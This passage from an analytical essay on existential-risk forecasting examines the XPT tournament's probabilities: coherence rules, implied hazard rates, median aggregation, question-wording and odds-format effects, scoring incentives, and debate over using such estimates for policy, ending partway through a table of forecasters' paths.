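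A coherent forecast cannot make extinction by a given date more likely than catastrophe by that date, but within an interval the hazard of extinction can exceed the hazard of a first catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster puts catastrophe at 10% by 2050 and 11% by 2100, and extinction at 0% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. After 2050, the hazard of extinction is more than four times the hazard of a first catastrophe. These forecasts are coherent because a catastrophe before 2050 could leave a weakened population that dies out later.

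The chance of extinction from any one cause cannot exceed the chance of extinction from all causes. If AI has a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, the total must be at least 3%. Extinction happens only once, so if each possible extinction is counted under one cause and the list includes a line for all unnamed causes, the chances must add up exactly to the total. With 3% for AI, 1% for nuclear war and 0.5% for everything else, the total is 4.5%. More than one kind of catastrophe can happen, so the chance of at least one can be lower than the sum. If nuclear catastrophe has a 4% chance and AI catastrophe 2.13%, the chance of at least one is between 4% and 6.13%, and it is 6.04% if the two are independent.

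The probability for a long period must equal the one calculated from the shorter periods within it. Someone who gives 5% by 2050, and 10% for the next fifty years if humanity survives until then, must also give 14.5% by 2100, because the probability of surviving both periods is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. If the same person says 20% by 2100, at least one of the three numbers has to change. The XPT asked only for cumulative probabilities, so its participants gave no separate figure for 2050 to 2100 that could conflict with the others.

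Conditional forecasts can conflict in the same way, because the chance of extinction from AI can't be lower than the chance that AGI arrives multiplied by the chance of extinction if it does. Hadshar reports a survey of XPT participants after the tournament, in which 78 superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, and 1% if AGI had arisen by 2070. These answers are consistent only if the chance of AGI by 2070 is at most 22.5%. The superforecasters' median for that was 13%, which meets the condition.

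The AI experts put the risk at 2% overall and 6% if AGI arrives by 2070, so the chance of AGI by 2070 can be at most one in three. During the tournament, however, experts had given 2046 as the median arrival date of advanced AI. If they meant the same kind of AI both times, 2% is too low. This suggests an inconsistency but doesn't prove one, because the two definitions differ and medians don't have to obey the product rule for probabilities.

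### Strange paths that break no rule

Coherence is a weak requirement, because forecasts can obey every rule and still imply a hazard rate that stays at zero for twenty years or jumps a hundredfold overnight.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the public's median forecasts of nuclear extinction are 1% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. These imply hazards of 123 per 100,000 a year up to 2030, zero from 2030 to 2050, and 20 from 2050 to 2100. The same respondents' forecasts of nuclear catastrophe imply a hazard of 105 per 100,000 a year between 2030 and 2050. Taken literally, about a quarter of nuclear catastrophes before 2030 would end in extinction, but none between 2030 and 2050 could.

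A forecast of 1% for both 2030 and 2050 is coherent, but it implies zero hazard between those dates, which hardly anyone can believe. If people rounded to whole percentages, "1%" could mean anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, and the hazard between 2030 and 2050 could be as high as 50 per 100,000 a year.

The institute also asked about a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people, and the public's forecasts form another combination that is odd but breaks no rule. The chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2030, divided by the chance of such a use, is roughly how often such a use would lead to catastrophe. The superforecasters' medians imply 1 in 8 and the nuclear experts' about 1 in 5. The public's medians are 4% for catastrophe and 7% for use, which imply that more than half of such uses would lead to over 800 million deaths.

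Some forecasts seem to contradict each other only because they cover different events. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has shown a 0.5% chance of human extinction by 2100 alongside a chance of about 3.5% that the population falls by more than 95%. The two figures are compatible if about one in seven declines that large ends in extinction.

### Rules that forecasters have broken

In a blog comment, one XPT participant recalled a "shocking number" of careless answers, including higher probabilities for 2030 than for 2050, but gave no count and didn't know whether the organisers had removed them. Such cases can't be seen in the published medians, but anyone could count them in the individual answers, which the institute has released.

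A group's median forecasts can look coherent even when one member's forecasts aren't. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, another gives 3% and 4%, and a third gives 10% and 5%. The medians rise from 3% to 4%, although the third forecaster's probability falls. If everyone's probabilities rise or stay level, the median does too, so a falling median would prove that someone had broken the rule, as long as the same people answered for both dates. The same logic applies when comparing the probability of extinction with that of catastrophe, or the risk from one cause with the total risk.

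The XPT medians pass all of these checks. They never fall for later dates, for any cause or group that the institute and Hadshar report. The median for extinction never exceeds the median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' median for any single cause never exceeds their median for the total.

Other surveys have worse inconsistencies. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The survey also included a question about the chance of the same outcome through human inability to control advanced AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, yet it received the higher probability. If different people answered each question, each person may have been consistent, but the two results still can't both be right.

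Two forecasts in the XPT also come close to contradicting each other. The institute asked which country would be the first to use a nuclear weapon against another nuclear power or its ally by 2030. The nuclear experts' median for no such use was 93.39%, which leaves 6.6% for some use. Their median for a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people anywhere by 2030 was lower, at 4.5%, although that event looks broader. The answers are compatible only if the first use might kill fewer than 1,000 people, for example in a strike on a ship. Only four or five experts answered these questions, so careless answers from one or two of them could also explain the difference.

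### Do the causes add up to the total?

The superforecasters forecast extinction from all causes and from each single cause separately, so their total can be checked against its parts. The hazards below are per 100,000 per year.

| Extinction hazard | To 2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.01 | 1.5 | 7.0 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.12 | 0.45 | 1.3 |
| Natural causes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
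| Sum of the three | 0.18 | 2.0 | 8.4 |
| Stated total | 1.2 | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| Sum as a share of the total | 15% | 14% | 59% |

The three causes account for about a seventh of the total before 2050 and three-fifths after it. The list leaves out some causes, so a shortfall breaks no rule. But the missing part is large, and it oddly falls by more than half, from 12.5 per 100,000 a year between 2030 and 2050 to 5.7 afterwards.

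The main tournament's omission of pathogens explains very little. Even if the superforecasters' entire 0.012% probability of extinction from pathogens by 2100 fell between 2030 and 2050, it would raise the sum for those years only from 2.0 to 2.6.

Causes that nobody listed, such as a new technology, could in principle account for the gap. But they would have to be about eight times as dangerous as AI between 2030 and 2050, and then their danger would have to fall by more than half. It is hard to see why superforecasters would expect that.

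A group's median forecast of total risk can exceed the sum of its median forecasts for each cause, even when every forecaster is coherent. Suppose three forecasters each give 1% to a different one of three causes and 0.01% to the other two. Each forecaster's total is 1.02%, so the median total is also 1.02%. But the median for each cause is 0.01%, and those medians add up to 0.03%, so the median total is 34 times their sum.

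Exactly one option in the nuclear question about countries must come true, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. The medians add up to 99.5% for the superforecasters, 98.0% for the nuclear experts and 100.9% for the general existential-risk experts. The superforecasters' median leaves a 2.7% chance of some nuclear use, but their medians for the separate countries and other actors add up to only 2.2%, about a fifth less.

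Extinction forecasts vary far more from person to person, so the shortfall can be much larger. The superforecasters' highest estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 is about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero estimate.

Means provide a better test, because they must add up if the same people answer every question. Across all XPT participants, again without the zeros, the median yearly risk of extinction up to 2100 is 0.029%, and the medians for the three causes add up to 0.014%, about half of that. The mean yearly risk is 0.165%, and the means for the three causes add up to 0.149%, or 90% of it. Most of the gap over the whole period therefore seems to come from using medians.

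This doesn't make the mean a better forecast, because a few very high answers dominate it. A single answer supplies about 70% of the mean for natural causes. The calculation also pools experts with superforecasters and runs only to 2100. Participants' answers are generally more scattered for 2030 than for 2100, most clearly for AI, which would make medians fall further short at early dates. That fits the table, but confirming it would require a calculation with the means for 2030 and 2050.

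Until someone does that calculation, subtracting one median hazard from another is unreliable. The apparent fall in the non-AI hazard after 2050 may come entirely from using medians.

For catastrophe, the forecasts are larger and the medians for individual causes come much closer to the total. By 2100, the superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear weapons, natural causes and pathogens add up to 7.98%, while their stated total is 9.05%. If the causes are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is 7.8%, which leaves about 1.3 percentage points for unlisted causes and the effect of using medians.

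### Consistency tests in economic forecasting

Central banks and survey panels publish economic forecasts for periods from the next quarter to several years ahead. Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, derived tests for such forecasts, including some that need no data on what happened.

In their setup, unlike the XPT's, the target, such as inflation in a particular quarter, stays fixed, and the forecaster revises the forecast as that quarter approaches. They call the time remaining the horizon, but it is called the lead time here because "horizon" already means a date.

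The tests assume a forecaster who uses all the available information and wants to keep squared errors small. With a long lead time there is little information, so good forecasts stay close to the average. A weather forecaster might give every day a 30% chance of rain a month ahead, but 5% or 90% the evening before. The variance of good forecasts should therefore stay the same or grow as the lead time gets shorter. If the long-range forecasts vary more than the short-range ones, the forecaster is reacting to noise, and this can be checked without knowing the outcomes.

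When a forecast is revised, the change from a year ahead to a quarter ahead should, on average, be at least as large as the change from two quarters ahead to one quarter ahead, because more news arrives over the longer interval.

| Property of good forecasts | Can it be tested before the outcome is known? |
|---|---|
| Squared errors are larger at longer lead times | Only with the latest forecast in place of the outcome |
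| Forecasts vary less at longer lead times | Yes |
| Revisions are larger over longer intervals | Yes |
| Forecasts at longer lead times track the outcome less closely | Only with the latest forecast in place of the outcome |
| The variance of a revision is at most twice its covariance with the outcome | Only with the latest forecast in place of the outcome |

The latest forecast can stand in for the outcome because a rational forecaster's earlier forecasts should relate to the latest one much as they would to the outcome. Economists find this useful even after the event, since statistical agencies often keep revising figures such as output for years.

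Forecasts can also be tested by regression. The traditional test regresses the outcome on a single forecast and checks that the intercept is zero and the slope is one. Patton and Timmermann instead regress the outcome on the earliest forecast and every later revision, which tests all the lead times in one equation. When they applied their tests to the US Federal Reserve's internal forecasts of output growth and inflation, they detected departures from rationality that the traditional regressions often missed.

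Patton and Timmermann acknowledge a serious limit of the tests that don't use outcome data. Someone could invent an economy, forecast it perfectly and submit the results as forecasts of the real one. They would pass, because these tests check only whether the forecasts agree with one another.

These tests are hard to apply to existential risk forecasts for two further reasons. They average over many targets, such as inflation in each of a hundred quarters, but extinction by 2100 is one target. They also require revised forecasts, and the XPT produced a single set of final forecasts for each question. A repeated survey, such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025, could supply revisions. The tests would work best on the survey's nearer-term questions, which have many targets, but the results would measure the forecasters' general habits.

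The other obstacle is that only survivors can revise their forecasts. A rational forecaster shouldn't expect to revise a probability in a predictable direction, but anyone alive to revise an extinction forecast has already learned that humanity survived until then. For example, if a constant hazard gives a 16.7% chance of extinction between the end of 2025 and the end of 2100, the remaining chance after ten years without extinction is 14.6%. Every surviving forecaster would revise downwards, and a careless test would treat that as a bias. Such a test leaves out the 2.4% of futures in which humanity dies out in those ten years. Counting those futures as forecasts of 100% brings the average back to 16.7%.

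### Repairing incoherent answers

An analyst who finds an incoherent answer can leave it out, ask the forecaster again or change the numbers. Asking again is best, because only the forecaster knows what went wrong, but it is seldom possible once a survey has closed. Leaving people out has the largest effect in small groups. With 29 AI experts, removing a few could move the median noticeably, especially if they tend to give unusually high or low answers.

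Changing the numbers usually means adjusting them so that the path never falls from one date to the next. Suppose someone at the end of 2025 forecasts 3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 6% by 2100. Here are four possible repairs, with the hazards they imply.

| Repair | Repaired probabilities | Hazard per year to 2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3%, 2%, 6% | 0.61% | −0.05% | 0.08% |
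| Raise the 2050 answer | 3%, 3%, 6% | 0.61% | 0 | 0.06% |
| Lower the 2030 answer | 2%, 2%, 6% | 0.40% | 0 | 0.08% |
| Average the two answers | 2.5%, 2.5%, 6% | 0.51% | 0 | 0.07% |
| Put the answers in order | 2%, 3%, 6% | 0.40% | 0.05% | 0.06% |

Three of the four repairs create twenty years without any risk, which the forecaster never predicted. Readers of the repaired data can't distinguish this forecaster from one who gave the same probability for both dates. All four repairs also keep the hazard at least five times higher before 2030 than afterwards, although that early peak may be the mistake. The forecasts of 2% and 6% fit a constant hazard of about 0.08% a year almost exactly, which would give 0.4% by 2030, so the forecaster may have meant 0.3% and typed 3%.

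Fitting a smooth curve, such as a constant hazard, avoids the gaps but hides more. It builds in an assumption about whether risk rises or falls, and the fitted path can look equally tidy whether the original forecasts were careful or careless.

Repairs across causes can distort the forecasts even more. To make the superforecasters' hazards for the three causes add up to their stated total, an analyst could multiply all three by 7.3 for 2030 to 2050 and by 1.7 for 2050 to 2100. The AI hazard would then be 10.9 per 100,000 a year in the first period and 11.8 in the second, so the nearly fivefold rise in the original medians would almost disappear. Scaling the total down to match the causes would keep that rise, but would cut the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction by 2050 from 0.3% to about 0.04%.

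## How question wording, number scales and scoring shape the path

Survey design can change the hazard path a forecast implies, just as an analyst does later by repairing an incoherent forecast. People's answers depend on how the question describes the period, whether they reply in percentages or odds, and how the organisers will score them. Any of these can change the path even if the forecasts are coherent.

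### Answers that hardly change with the period

In early 2012, forecasters in a tournament estimated the chance that Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria would fall. Barbara Mellers, a psychologist who led one of the competing teams with Philip Tetlock, used the question to test whether people take the length of a period into account. One randomly chosen group estimated the chance of a fall within three months, and another within six. Regular forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six, while superforecasters gave 15% and 24%.

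The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had predicted that most people would ignore the time frame, just as people asked about the deaths of migratory birds had given similar answers for 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds. Kahneman thought people replace a hard question with an easier one. Here the easier question is whether the arguments that the regime will fall are stronger than the arguments that it will not, and the answer is the same for any number of months.

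The regular forecasters' answers imply a hazard of 17% a month for the first three months and 0.6% a month for the next three. Hardly anyone can have believed that Assad's risk would drop thirtyfold that quickly. At a constant hazard, a 40% probability over three months implies 64% over six. The superforecasters' hazard falls from 5.4% to 3.7% a month, and their six-month probability was 24%, compared with 28% at a constant hazard. Some of that decline may be real, since a regime that survives three months may be sturdier than it looked.

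The Assad question is an unusually bad case. In Mellers's other tests, regular forecasters gave higher probabilities for longer periods, but the increases were too small. Tetlock described the same difficulty in telling six months from twelve in *A Short Course in Superforecasting* (Edge, 2015).

The same habit would distort forecasts for 2050 and 2100. Suppose that at the end of 2025 a forecaster believes in a steady risk of 0.2% a year, which implies 4.9% by 2050 and 13.9% by 2100. The forecaster writes 5% for 2050, then adjusts too little for 2100 and gives an answer below 13.9%.

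| Answer for 2050 | Answer for 2100 | Implied hazard per year, 2025–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 0.21% | 0.20% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| 5% | 7% | 0.21% | 0.04% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.21% | 0 |

A forecaster who expects no fall in the hazard may answer 5% for 2050 and 10% for 2100 because the two figures look reasonable together. These answers imply that the hazard halves after 2050.

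The superforecasters' Assad answers give a rough idea of how large this effect could be in the XPT. Their cumulative hazard grew 1.69 times when the period doubled, whereas a constant risk would have doubled it. If XPT participants believed in a constant risk but their cumulative hazard also grew only 1.69 times with each doubling of the period, their implied hazard would drop by 37% after 2030 and by another 23% after 2050. For nuclear catastrophe, the XPT superforecasters' hazard drops by a third after 2050 and the nuclear experts' by a fifth, so insensitivity to the period could account for much or all of that decline. But it should also have produced a drop after 2030, which neither group's forecasts show. XPT participants were probably more sensitive to the period than Mellers's forecasters, because they answered for all three dates and Mellers's forecasters each saw only one period.

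Insensitivity to the length of the period makes implied hazards fall over time, so it can't explain why the implied hazard of AI extinction rises. If it affected those answers too, the forecasters believed the hazard would rise even more steeply than their numbers imply.

### Dividing the period or the event

Splitting an event into parts, which psychologists call unpacking, tends to raise its judged probability. In their 1994 support theory, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people judge a description of an event, and that a fuller description brings more possibilities to mind. In one of their experiments, students put the chance that a death had a natural cause at 58% on average. Other students gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes, and the averages added up to 73%. In the class that Edge published, Tetlock compared insensitivity to time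 with the related mistake of judging a story about a dam more probable when it has more detail. Adding detail can only make a story less probable, but most people don't find this obvious.

If unpacking affects periods of time as it does causes of death, people will give the decades of a century a higher total risk than the century as a whole. For example, someone might give 8% for 2030 to 2100, but 2% for each of the seven decades when asked about them separately. The decades compound to 13.2%, which raises the average hazard from 0.12% to 0.20% a year. A survey that asked about 2030 to 2050 as one period and each later decade separately could create a rise in the hazard after 2050 through its layout alone.

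The XPT's nested horizons avoid the unpacking problem for time. The tournament did split extinction by cause, but the mean forecasts for the three causes added up to slightly less than the mean total, so there is no clear sign of unpacking. A small effect could still be hidden, because the total includes causes that weren't listed.

Splitting an event into steps that must all happen can lower its estimated probability instead. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. The result is 1.6% if the stages are independent, but a candidate who survives the early stages is likely to do well in the later ones. Forecasters who multiply the probabilities of the steps towards an AI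 disaster can underestimate the risk in the same way.

People also misjudge how small risks build up. A driver with a 1 in 4 million chance of dying on each trip has about a 1% chance of dying over 40,000 trips. In the 1970s Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people were more willing to wear seat belts after seeing the lifetime risk than after seeing the risk of a single trip.

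Someone who thinks in yearly risks can therefore give good answers for near dates and poor ones for distant dates. A steady risk of 1% a year comes to 4.9% over five years and 53% over 75. If a forecaster at the end of 2025 correctly gives 4.9% for 2030 but guesses 20% for 2100, the implied hazard drops from 1% a year to 0.25% a year after 2030. Organisers could counter both this error and insensitivity to the length of the period by showing participants the yearly rates their answers imply and letting them revise.

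### Percentages and odds

The largest effect of wording on extinction forecasts comes from the public survey that accompanied the XPT. In that survey of 912 college graduates, the median probabilities by 2100 were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute then gave members of the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to answer by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

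The first answer fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000. Accounts of the experiment sometimes confuse the two answers. titotal quotes the institute's passage correctly but then gives 1 in 30 million as the new figure for extinction in general. In the institute's report, that figure applies only to extinction caused by AI.

Both sets of answers are hard to believe. A 5% chance of extinction by 2100 averages 66 per 100,000 a year, about five times the superforecasters' rate. The public's revised answer, given as odds, is so low that the superforecasters' estimate for natural causes alone, 0.0043% by 2100, is about 650 times the public's figure for all causes.

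The institute changed the format and the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. In later work it removed the smallest probabilities from the list of examples. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that several respondents then chose the lowest number left on the list. They may be badly calibrated, or just trying to convey that the risk is very low.

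titotal explains the drop by anchoring, the tendency of uncertain estimates to drift towards whatever number a person has just seen. In a well-known experiment, people gave higher estimates of the number of African countries in the United Nations after a roulette wheel had landed on a high number. Anchoring may work in both directions here. Odds call lotteries to mind, while the percentages people meet in daily life are nearly all between 1 and 100.

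titotal also describes a "humility bias". An imaginary friend, asked whether the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption within 50 years, replies that 99% confidence in safety would be arrogant and settles on 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. A similar misjudgement may explain why Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, presented a 15% chance of human extinction from AI as the view of an optimist.

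Examples can also correct an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that a given American would die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed below 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, closer to the true answer of about 1 in 50,000. This was only one person's guess, but it shows that examples of rare events don't always lower estimates. The institute has been testing formats on questions like this one, where the frequency is known. Karger reported that, with a few hundred participants so far, some formats had produced more accurate answers than others.

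The effect of a number scale on the path of risk depends largely on whether it changes the answers for every date by the same factor. If using odds instead of percentages had cut a forecaster's answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100 equally, the hazard would be far lower throughout and would rise or fall in the same proportions. If the forecaster had been unwilling to write any percentage below 1%, the change of scale would matter most for 2030, when the forecaster's actual estimate is smallest. The percentage scale would then have moved risk into the earliest interval. The institute's comparison covers only 2100, so it can't show which of these happened.

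When Karger spoke to Rodriguez in 2024, the institute had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts. Both groups would probably shift less than the public did, because many experts already had considered views and the superforecasters already used very small numbers, including a median of one in a million for AI extinction by 2030. But even a much smaller shift would matter. The public's estimate fell by a factor of 600,000. If the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction by 2100 fell by a factor of 600, it would become about 0.0006%.

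### A scoring rule that changes in 2030

The XPT's organisers could score a forecast for 2024 or 2030 against what happened. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' answers. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a domain with "slow accuracy feedback". Reciprocal scoring provides some feedback while the outcome is still decades away.

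Reciprocal scoring pays each member of one group for guessing the median forecast of a second group, which works separately on the same question. If the second group is trying to find the truth, and nobody in the first group has a better clue to its median than the truth, the first group's best strategy is to look for the truth too. In trials that included predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts as good as those made under ordinary scoring.

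*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that the strategy works only if extra effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and they have no easier way to predict the others. According to the essay, the first condition is doubtful for AI extinction, where there is little evidence to discover. The second will be harder to meet in future, because the published XPT medians give every later forecaster an obvious number to guess. If this is right, a repeat of the tournament could reproduce the 2022 path even if fresh thinking would have produced a different one.

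The XPT scores forecasts for dates up to 2030 against outcomes and forecasts for later dates against other people's answers. Several implied hazards jump after 2030. The superforecasters' hazard for AI extinction rises more than a hundredfold, and the AI experts' more than twentyfold. The change in scoring could contribute to the jump. A forecast of extinction by 2030 can be scored only if someone survives to score it, in which case zero was the best answer. Forecasters therefore have a real but tiny incentive to lower their 2030 forecasts. Under a quadratic rule, which penalizes the square of the error, a forecast of 0.02% loses 0.00000004 points out of a possible 1. Zero is no longer a safe answer for later dates, because other people's answers may be higher.

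Participants forecast the other risks under the same rules, yet the implied hazards for nuclear catastrophe and natural extinction barely move at 2030, so the change of rule doesn't create a jump by itself. It may have exaggerated the jump for AI, but most of that jump must come from something particular to AI, such as when forecasters expected advanced systems to arrive.

Scoring can also push forecasts towards early dates if forecasters prefer to be rewarded sooner. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, study questions that resolve as soon as the event happens, but otherwise stay open until a deadline. For example, if Alice has won the first match of a best-of-three series against an evenly matched opponent, she can win the series in the second match but can lose it only in the third. A forecaster who prefers early rewards therefore cares more about being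 right if Alice wins quickly. Alice's chance of winning the series is 75%, but a forecaster who values a reward after the second match 10% more than one after the third does best by saying 76%.

The distortion grows with the waiting time. Suppose a forecaster is sure that an event will happen within 20 years, thinks every year is equally likely, and discounts future rewards by 5% a year. The forecaster believes there is a 50% chance that the event will happen in the first ten years, but under the usual score for forecasts of a date, Hoga and Lehmann's formula gives 62% as the best report. The implied hazard for those early years is therefore too high.

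Hoga and Lehmann tested whether people behave this way by analysing forecasts on Metaculus, a website that awards reputation points when a question resolves. They compared 775 questions with a fixed resolution date, such as elections, with 798 questions on events that could happen early, such as a president dissolving parliament. Events that forecasters gave a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time in the fixed-date group and 17.1% of the time in the other.

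The gap remained when they compared each of 202 forecasters' answers to the two types of question and weighted the topics to match. When an event could come early, forecasters gave an average of 79% to events that happened 70% of the time. A general tendency to expect dramatic events could produce the same pattern. Against this explanation, Hoga and Lehmann found that forecasts were too low on a limited set of reversed questions, which only a "no" could settle early.

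Half of the forecasts looked no more than about four months ahead, and Hoga and Lehmann expect the effect to be larger over longer periods. On a site that awards points when the event occurs, it could inflate forecasts of the near-term risk of a nuclear detonation or a catastrophe. It can't inflate forecasts of extinction, since nobody would be left to receive the points. To avoid the effect, Hoga and Lehmann prefer to ask what will have happened by a fixed date and withhold every reward until then.

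The XPT asked about fixed dates but had no way to check forecasts for the distant ones. Karger and colleagues report that participants with strong concerns about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. They suggest that people searched more freely for confirming evidence "as the risks of embarrassing accuracy feedback receded". The same participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range AI forecasts would be.

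A simpler explanation is that these people expected the danger later, once advanced AI had arrived. A smaller study by the institute, which Karger described to Rodriguez, suggests how much timing can matter. Its 22 participants included people concerned about AI and sceptics. The concerned group saw a 40% chance, over the next thousand years, of an outcome as bad as extinction or the loss of half the population with a large drop in wellbeing, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. For AI risk by 2100, the concerned group's figure was 25% and the sceptics' was 0.1%.

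Beliefs about AI timing explain why concerned participants' forecasts become extreme only at long range, but not why they overestimated other people's forecasts. The overestimates fit better with the idea that these participants found their own arguments more persuasive than others did. Both explanations may be right. Organisers could measure the effect of feedback by asking people to forecast a 2035 event, telling half that they will be scored against the outcome and half that they will be scored reciprocally. Beliefs about AI timing should be the same in both halves, so any difference in their forecasts would come from the scoring rule.

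Forecasts from the XPT's best predictors, as ranked by reciprocal scoring, implied lower hazards for AI extinction than those of the full groups. People who overestimated everyone else's AI forecasts would score badly and drop out of that subset, so its lower numbers are weak evidence that the danger is lower.

### What the 38 resolved questions can show

The Forecasting Research Institute found that, on XPT questions resolved by mid-2025, participants had overestimated progress in climate technology and underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

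The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Taking the median of their answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The institute found weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

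Those conditions are the opposite of the ones that matter for 2100. Always predicting no change is useless for forecasting an unprecedented disaster, even if it scores best on most questions over three years. Forecasters who were more accurate in the near term also did not tend to give higher or lower estimates of risk by 2100.

The public scored much worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Yet when it answered in percentages, its forecasts of extinction by 2100 fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. People who forecast badly can give a plausible-looking number for 2100, so agreement between groups is poor evidence of skill.

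Survival can't settle the dispute soon either. The AI experts' median forecast of human extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.02%, and the superforecasters' was 0.0001%, so survival to the end of 2030 would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.0002. For an AI catastrophe by the end of 2050, the forecasts were 5% and 0.73%, so avoiding one would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.045.

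The questions that resolve in 2030 will be more useful for testing the beliefs behind the risk forecasts. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. But the answers may not change people's views of the danger. In the study of 22 concerned and sceptical forecasters, participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds. They expected the best one to narrow the gap between the two groups, which was about 25 percentage points, by about one point.

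### Are these probabilities good enough for policy?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not act on any of these forecasts, though it does not object to forecasting as a field of research. It argues that a government owes people a justification when it restricts what they may do, for example by limiting the release of AI models. If that justification rests on a probability, the probability must be supported by past cases, a reliable theory or the forecaster's record.

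Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past cases because there are thousands of similar drivers. Human extinction by AI has no close precedent, and we can learn little from the industrial revolution or the extinction of animal species about whether people will lose control of superintelligent machines. Physicists can use theory to estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact by extrapolating from the many small ones, but no comparable model exists for technological progress and government.

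The remaining support is the forecasters' record, and a thought experiment illustrates its limits. One forecaster knows the exact probability of every event. Another gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%, so a one-in-a-million risk becomes 1%. If the questions' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, showing reliably that the first forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the quadratic score, whereas the XPT has resolved 38 questions.

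Karger's experiments on known rare events partly address this problem. When the frequency of an event such as death by lightning is on record, researchers can compare an estimate with it instead of waiting for millions of outcomes. This can identify people who never give an estimate below 1%, but it can't show that someone who estimates lightning deaths accurately will do the same for the risk from a technology that doesn't yet exist. The lack of precedents therefore remains the stronger objection.

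The writers also suspect that the errors are mostly overestimates. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and concern about existential risk is common among forecasters. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event occurs, which encourages uncertain forecasters to err on the high side. This incentive is weak for extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecast. The writers leave aside reasons why forecasts might be too low, because they think people who want restrictive policies carry the burden of proof.

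A reader's comment beneath the essay points out that uncertainty also applies to the essay's own position. The essay says that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a confident forecast. It recommends policies that would do good even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter asks whether governments should also want policies that would do good if the risk is high.

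In the interview with Rodriguez, Karger defends the forecasts by arguing that officials already rely on unstated ones. Officials who hold a hearing about existential risk assume that the risk is big enough to discuss, and a published number lets critics explain where they disagree. Economists have surveyed professional forecasters about inflation and growth since the 1960s, and Karger wants a similar record for existential risk so that researchers can see how beliefs change.

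This is a good reason to collect the forecasts, but a much weaker reason to base policy on their exact level. A new format and a few examples can change the public's answer by a factor of 750,000, so a cost-benefit calculation that multiplies that answer by eight billion lives will mostly reflect how the question was asked. Karger accepts part of this, and advises people who use the numbers in models to add more uncertainty to them. Policy may not need the exact level. Karger suspects that people whose estimates differ tenfold might still agree on a liability law for AI, and would like researchers to ask them about such policies directly.

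## When averaging forecasters creates or hides a trend

Forecasters rarely agree, so researchers summarise a group's forecasts with a median or average at each date. Most of the group hazard rates above come from these summaries. Such a rate can rise even when every forecaster expects risk to fall, and it can fall even when every forecaster expects risk to stay level or rise.

### A median path that belongs to nobody

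The median is the middle forecast, and it can come from different people for different dates. Suppose that at the end of 2022 three forecasters give the following chances of some disaster, shown with the yearly hazard each implies.

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard to 2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4% | 5% | 6% | 0.51% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Ben | 1.5% | 4.5% | 11% | 0.19% | 0.15% | 0.14% |
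| Carla | 5% | 15% | 30% | 0.64% | 0.56% | 0.39% |
| Median | 4% | 5% | 11% | 0.51% | 0.05% | 0.13% |
| Mean | 3.5% | 8.2% | 15.7% | 0.45% | 0.25% | 0.17% |

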